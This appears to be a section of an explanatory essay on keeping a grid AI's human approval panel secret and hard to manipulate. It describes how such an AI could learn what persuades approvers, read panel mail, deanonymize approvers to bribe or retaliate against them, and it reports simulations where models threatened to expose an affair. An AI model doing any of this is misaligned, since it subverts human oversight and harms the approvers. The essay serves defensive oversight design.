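Suppose the panel refuses the grid AI's request because a false relay signal would have cut power to the hospital in three of 40 simulated storms. Unless the panel explains its refusal, nobody can fix the plan, or appeal if the panel misread the simulations. But a full explanation would also show the AI which three storms exposed the fault and which arguments nearly persuaded the panel, so it could adjust the plan for those storms alone.

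One compromise is to give one ground for each refusal from a fixed list, such as missing evidence, a fault in the plan, danger to a critical customer, no way to undo the change, or too broad a scope. With eight grounds, 20 refusals reveal at most 60 bits, far less than one 200-word explanation could. But "danger to a critical customer" omits details such as relays, so the AI might fix the wrong thing and ask again, which would take up another panel's time and give the AI another answer to learn from.

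Alternatively, someone outside the panel could write a short summary: "The plan does not respond safely to false relay signals." This identifies the fault without naming the three storms or repeating anyone's phrasing, which might hint at who wrote it. An independent laboratory could then test the revised plan on 40 new storms. A plan that handles false signals should pass, while one adjusted only for the original three storms probably won't. The writer may misunderstand the panel, so an approver should check the summary before release. The writer would also know enough about the panel's deliberations to be a target for bribery.

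The panel could instead give full reasons only to the auditor. This is the best arrangement for detecting bias or carelessness, and the AI learns only the result. But the relay fault won't get repaired unless the auditor can report it to someone who can fix it.

The utility can combine these options by giving each party a different amount of detail. The AI would receive a fixed ground, the engineers who maintain it would receive the summary, and the auditor and any appeal panel would receive the full reasons. The engineers could then repair the relay logic without telling the AI which arguments had worked. They would also have to keep the panel's decisions out of the AI's training data, because training on them could teach the AI what wins approval.

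An approval needs less explanation than a refusal. The AI must be told any conditions attached to its new authority, but it has no rejected request to fix, so the panel's reasons for approving would mainly teach it what persuades the panel. The auditor should still receive those reasons, because wrongly granting a request is more dangerous than wrongly refusing one.

No experiment seems to have compared these ways of giving reasons with an AI that keeps applying. A utility can't take back detail once the AI has seen it, so it could start with fixed grounds and add detail if sound requests keep failing for the same reason.

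### Panel discussions in company mail

All of this depends on the AI learning only what the panel chooses to release. Office assistants such as Microsoft 365 Copilot can already draw on a worker's mail, files and meeting transcripts to answer questions. If the grid AI had similar access to an approver's account, it could read her draft opinion before she voted.

Models can misuse such access. In simulations Anthropic ran in 2025, models read company email, learned of an affair, and threatened to reveal it. Anthropic had deliberately given them access to the email, so the simulations are evidence of what a model might do with a company's mail, but not of how often a real company would leave a panel's messages exposed.

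Secret votes can be worse than public ones if the AI can see them. Dal Bó notes that if a briber can observe secret votes through a spy, it would be better to publish them, so that the public knows as much as the briber. For the grid, it would be better still to cut off the AI's access. The panel could meet in person, turn off automatic transcription, and keep its notes on paper or on machines that no AI agent can reach.

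The utility could also test whether the AI is reading the panel's files by planting an invented objection in them, one that nobody would otherwise think of. If the AI's next request answers that objection, the files have probably leaked.

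## Working out identities from indirect signals

Premise 3 is that the AI can't work out what the arrangement hides. *Deanonymization* means working out who an unnamed person is from other information. Nobody seems to have tried to deanonymize a panel of approvers, but in 2026 several research groups measured how well language models can deanonymize forum users, scientists, programmers and journalists. Their results suggest that premise 3 is true when the utility draws the panel and becomes less true with everything the panel does afterwards.

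### How many clues it takes

A clue that fits a fraction *f* of the pool supplies log₂(1/*f*) of the 5.9 bits that the AI needs to pick one approver out of 60. Suppose the utility has offices in several time zones, and the hour of an approver's reply suggests a zone where a third of the pool works. That gives the AI 1.6 bits. If her question shows a speciality that a fifth of the pool shares, the AI gains another 2.3 bits. It is then 2 bits short, which leaves four people:

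60 × 1/3 × 1/5 = 4.

This assumes that the two clues are independent, so that the 12 specialists are spread across the time zones like everyone else. If all 12 work in the same zone, the hour of the reply rules none of them out. If only one works in the zone that the hour suggests, the two clues identify her. The utility can check for this by counting how many people in its pool share each combination of office and speciality.

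Most clues only raise the probability that a particular person is the approver. Suppose an unusual phrase is ten times as likely to come from one particular engineer as from anyone else in the pool. Seeing that phrase raises the probability that she is the approver from 1.7% to 14%. A second independent clue of the same strength raises it to 63%, and a third to 94%. Linkability is dangerous partly because an AI that knows three questions came from the same person can combine the clues in all three.

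### What an approval process gives off

Many ordinary activities can supply such clues, and the utility can do something about each of them:

| Signal | What it might suggest | What the utility can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wording of questions and reasons | Habits of phrasing, first language, training | Have one editor put everything into a standard style |
| Time of replies | Shift, time zone, working habits | Send every answer at a fixed time |
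| Expertise shown | A speciality that someone on the panel has | Put the same broad set of questions to the AI every time |
| Calendars and access logs | Who was free, who opened the request, who entered the meeting room | Keep these records where the AI can't read them |
| Absences | Who stopped answering routine messages during a hearing | Reserve the same hours for everyone in the pool |
| Public statements | Known opinions, or a remark about an unusually busy week | Ask members of the pool not to mention their service |

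Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, tested clues much like those in access logs. They gave language models two tables, each describing ten invented people without names that would connect them. Exactly one person appeared in both tables. In one version of the test, the shared details concerned time and place, such as when someone started work and when they entered a restricted area. The models made the connection in this many of 20 cases:

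| What the user asked for | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An ordinary analysis of the data | 5 | 5 | 14 |
| Anyone who appears in both tables | 8 | 18 | 17 |
| A particular person's record | 12 | 13 | 19 |

A random guess at the matching pair would be right one time in 100. In the first row, Claude 4.5 usually identified the person while comparing the tables, although nobody had asked it to. The grid AI could similarly work out who is on a panel while doing a harmless job such as analysing overtime. Real logs are messier than these tables, though, and may not contain a match.

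Ko and colleagues also repeated a classic test with film ratings from 1,000 Netflix users. They gave GPT-5 two of one user's ratings, with the dates off by up to three weeks and the scores sometimes off by one star. GPT-5 identified the right user 79% of the time, compared with 56–60% for an algorithm experts had designed for the task. Two imprecise facts can therefore supply about ten bits of identifying information if the AI can compare them with a full record of everyone.

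### Identifying people from what they write

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could identify people from their online posts. Their sample was 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. A language model summarized each user's posts and removed names, links and account names. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify the user, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person. It named 226 people correctly and 25 incorrectly, and mostly gave no answer for the rest.

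*Recall* is the share of identifiable people whom the agent identified correctly, here 226 of 338, or 67%. *Precision* is the share of its answers that were right, here 226 of 251, or 90%. An agent can usually raise its precision by answering only when it is confident, but this lowers its recall. An AI that wants to bribe an approver needs high precision, because the wrong engineer may report the offer. An AI that only wants to adjust its wording can tolerate more mistakes.

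These users were easier to identify than most. They had linked to their LinkedIn pages, so they weren't trying to hide, but the researchers needed those links to check their matches. The cleaned profiles also still contained details such as institutions and the names of people the user knew. Lermen and colleagues say their recall figures may be too high for ordinary users, but argue that a careful attacker shouldn't make more wrong guesses about ordinary users than about the users in the study.

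Lermen and colleagues also tested the agent on 33 interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing names. The agent proposed 11 identities, and they judged nine correct, a precision of 82%. They had no list of the real participants, so they compared the interviews with the scientists' public profiles. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, had earlier linked six of 24 such interviews to particular scientific works, though when a work has several authors, the link doesn't always identify which of them gave the interview.

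In a larger test, Lermen and colleagues tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. An older method that compared details such as employers, cities and programming languages had a recall of 0.1% at 99% precision. Recall rose to 45.1% when language models summarized the accounts, found the 100 most similar ones, picked the best match and stated how confident they were. Without the step in which a model reasoned about the candidates, recall was 4.4%.

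At 90% precision, recall fell only from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000. If the same trend continued down to 60 candidates, recall would be about 76%, but the researchers didn't test this task on a pool that small.

### A short question from a small pool

People who had written more were much easier to identify. In another test, Lermen and colleagues matched Reddit users' posts in one film forum with their posts in others. At 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for people who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48.1% for people who had mentioned ten or more. This favours the utility, because an approver may write only a question or two, while a forum user may leave years of posts.

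But the AI may know all 60 people in the pool, and may have years of messages from engineers who work with it every day. It can also assume that the author is one of those 60 people.

*Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this combination of short texts and a small group. The researchers used programmers' conversations with AI coding agents, where the programmer typically wrote 58 words. They removed usernames, project names and file paths, then compared recent conversations with older ones whose authors they knew. About 30 programmers appeared in both sets. The researchers correctly matched at least one conversation for 50–75% of them, using a threshold that also produced a false match for 10% of the programmers who weren't in the older set. Random guessing matched no more than 5%. The method did much worse on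 general chatbot conversations, matching about 10% of a group of 500 to 1,500 people.

The 50–75% figure probably overstates the danger to someone who asks a single question. A programmer counted as identified after a single match, and the programmers averaged 27 conversations each across the whole data set. They probably returned to the same projects, so the subject of a conversation could reveal its author. The three approvers would all be writing about the same request, so the subject wouldn't help tell them apart.

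Pham and colleagues also tested linkability by sorting unnamed conversations into groups that seemed to share an author. On a scale where 1 is perfect, they scored about 0.4–0.6, against 0.1–0.3 for simple baselines such as random grouping. Identifying authors became harder when the older conversations were further in the past, so long gaps between a person's turns on the panel may help a little. The gaps won't help much if she writes to the AI every day for her normal job.

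A person in a small group can gradually reveal who they are through indirect details. Ko and colleagues gave an agent 30 ChatGPT conversations without names or addresses. In one case, the agent combined a rough location, an employer, a research topic, publications and dated events, and correctly named one member of a group of at most 12 people without having a list of the group. Most of the other conversations only narrowed the author down to a broad set of people, so the case is evidence only that such identification can happen.

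### Changing the style or the content

The AI might also recognize an approver by how she writes. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, tested this kind of identification on news articles. Their agent measured features such as sentence length, punctuation and variety of vocabulary, and a language model used these to judge who had written an article. They scored the agent with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 1.

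When the agent had to decide whether a particular journalist had written an article, it scored 0.674 with ten of the journalist's earlier articles and 0.827 with 500. Guessing would score about 0.5. When it had to choose among several journalists, with 500 articles from each, it scored 0.595 with three candidates and 0.363 with ten. Style alone would probably not be enough to pick one engineer out of 60, but it could help the AI choose among four people if it had already ruled out the others by time zone and speciality.

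Zhang and Zhang then used the agent's own explanations as a defence. The agent listed the features that had given the author away, and a language model rewrote the article to change them:

| Treatment of the article | F1 for one suspected journalist | True author among the agent's top three, with no suspect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.827 | 15.6% |
| Plain paraphrase | 0.762 | 3.5% |
| Rewriting guided by the agent | 0.561 | 1.2% |

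Guided rewriting reduced the agent's accuracy to close to chance. But Zhang and Zhang tested the rewritten text on the same agent that had advised on the rewriting, so an agent that looked for other features might do better.

Pham and colleagues had much less success with rewriting. They tried one tool that put conversations into a formal style and another that replaced names and removed quirks such as emoji and catchphrases. Neither substantially reduced the share of programmers they could identify.

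Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, got better results by changing the content. They started with 53 of the Anthropic interviews that an AI agent had linked to a person or a small group. After standard software had removed the names, three models could still identify between 26 and 40 of the interviewees. The researchers then used a language model to find details that could help identify someone through a web search and replace them with vaguer ones. This cut the number to between 0 and 7 and kept 72–76% of the information they wanted to preserve.

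These results are consistent if the content of people's writing usually identifies them more than its style does. Revealing content is harder to remove from a panel's questions than from an interview, because a question about false relay signals is useless if it doesn't mention relays. An editor could remove an approver's catchphrases, but the question would still show that somebody on the panel understands relays.

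### Finding voters from network traffic

The route a message takes can also reveal its sender. Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, has over a million *validators*, which vote on what to add to its record of payments. Each validator has a public number, but the people who run it would prefer to conceal which computer it is on. An attacker who knew could knock that computer offline when it was the validator's turn to add to the record.

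To reduce traffic, Ethereum divides validators' votes among 64 channels. By default, a computer passes on other validators' votes in only two of them, but it sends its own validators' votes to whichever channels they belong in, so a vote it sends outside its usual two probably came from one of its own validators. Heimbach, Vonlanthen and colleagues (2024), in *Deanonymizing Ethereum Validators*, used this pattern to locate 161,057 validators, over 15% of the total, with four computers in three days. They had no official list to check their results against, but when more than one of their computers had located validators on the same machine, the sets of validators were identical 96% of the time.

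A departure from routine revealed the validators, and an approver might depart from hers by opening a safety file that her normal job doesn't require. Heimbach and colleagues' method fails against a computer that passes on votes in all 64 channels, because its own votes don't stand out. The utility could similarly send the file to all 60 people in the pool. More copies would increase the risk of a leak, but the access log would no longer single out the panel.

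Ethereum could also route votes through intermediaries before spreading them, but validators earn more when they publish quickly, so the delay would cost them money. Delay is less of a problem for the grid, since a request for permanent new authority can usually wait a week.

### Forms, fixed dates and closed calendars

A fixed form could hide much of the panel's expertise. The utility could require the AI to answer the same 40 questions with every request, including one about false relay signals, so the AI couldn't infer from that question who was on the panel. But the form won't cover every fault, and an approver who notices something new must be able to ask about it. A technical secretary could reword these extra questions and mix them with questions from specialists outside the panel. The AI would then see a relay question without knowing whether it came from an approver, though the secretary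 would know more than she otherwise needed to.

The fixed answer date suggested earlier also hides what time of day the panel's members worked. Batching requests makes absences less revealing. If five panels meet in the same week, 15 people will miss their usual meetings instead of three. An AI that notices all 15 still has only a one-in-five chance of guessing which request any one of them is deciding. With 20 requests a year, the utility would have to hold hearings once a quarter to get batches of five. Alternatively, it could reserve the same afternoon for everyone in the pool, so that nobody's absence stood out. The 57 people who weren't on the panel could use the time for training.

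Keeping the AI out of the systems that schedule panels should come before either of these. Wording usually gives the AI weak clues that it has to combine, but a calendar entry can identify the whole panel at once. The grid AI may need some staffing information, but the utility could tell it that two qualified engineers are on duty without naming them, and have a separate non-AI system assign the panels.

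The utility could also instruct the AI not to identify approvers, but this may change what the AI says more than what it knows. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested models on invented interviews based on real people. Instructions to protect privacy reduced the models' accuracy at naming the person from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the responses that withheld the name, the model had already come across it in a web search. Removing names from the interviews was also a weak defence. In a sample of interviews that the models had been able to identify, at least one model could still identify the person in 85.3% after the names were removed.

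Ko and colleagues found that a privacy instruction reduced Claude 4.5's unprompted identifications from 77% of cases to 7%, with only a small loss in the quality of its analysis. This reduction is useful, but the measure counts only the identifications that the model revealed. An AI could work out who an approver is without revealing it, and still tailor its next request to her.

### Whether an approver's name is like a secret key

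Even good defences may stop working as AI improves. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised this objection to a similar idea in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021). An AI trained to answer questions honestly might instead learn to predict what a human would say. Hiding information about humans might prevent this by making them harder to predict.

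Christiano thought hiding information from the AI probably wasn't a good solution. The things people make and write reveal a lot about how they think, and the training itself would give the AI more information about them. He also worried about any safety method that depends on keeping "a fixed set of facts hidden from an increasingly-sophisticated ML system". He acknowledged that a moderate amount of leakage might be harmless, and said he might reconsider the idea if other approaches failed.

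He was more hopeful about making the training process too complex for the AI to predict, by including other AI systems whose abilities could also grow. He compared this to hiding a secret key instead of hiding how a system works. A cryptographic key is normally a random number, so an attacker who knows everything else about the system still can't deduce it, and the owner can replace it if it leaks.

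The LinkedIn test gives Christiano's worry some support. When Lermen and colleagues let the same model reason for longer about the same profiles, with no new information about the people in them, recall at 99% precision rose from 36.0% to 45.1%. The main model was GPT-5.2, and stronger models have appeared since.

A fresh random draw is like an encryption key. Even if the AI knows the rules and everyone in the pool, it has only a one-in-34,220 chance of guessing a panel before the panel does anything. Greater intelligence doesn't improve those odds, and the utility can draw again after a leak. But the draw is equivalent to a key of only about 15 bits, while modern encryption keys usually have at least 128.

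An approver's habits are more like Christiano's fixed set of facts. She brings the same speciality, vocabulary and working hours to every panel, and the utility can't replace them after a leak. If she has worked with the grid AI for ten years, it may have thousands of her messages. A future model could also reread the questions from an old hearing and work out who asked them. It would be too late to change that vote, but the AI could retaliate against her or use what it had learned when she next served. The utility should therefore remove old questions and answers from any storage the AI can reach.

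Rotation brings in new approvers, but they also have habits that could identify them, so the protection depends on how little each approver has to reveal while serving. A panel that reads a standard form offline and answers on a fixed date could mostly keep secret who was drawn. A panel that questions the AI freely in a chat window would probably lose much of that secrecy, especially over several requests.

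The random draw also lets the utility measure how much is leaking. After each of 20 hearings, it could give a separate AI everything the grid AI could see and ask it to name three likely approvers. Random guessing would produce about three correct names out of 60. Ten or more would happen by chance less than one time in a thousand, so the utility would know it had a leak. The utility should use a model at least as capable as the grid AI for this test, and repeat it on old hearings whenever a better model comes out.
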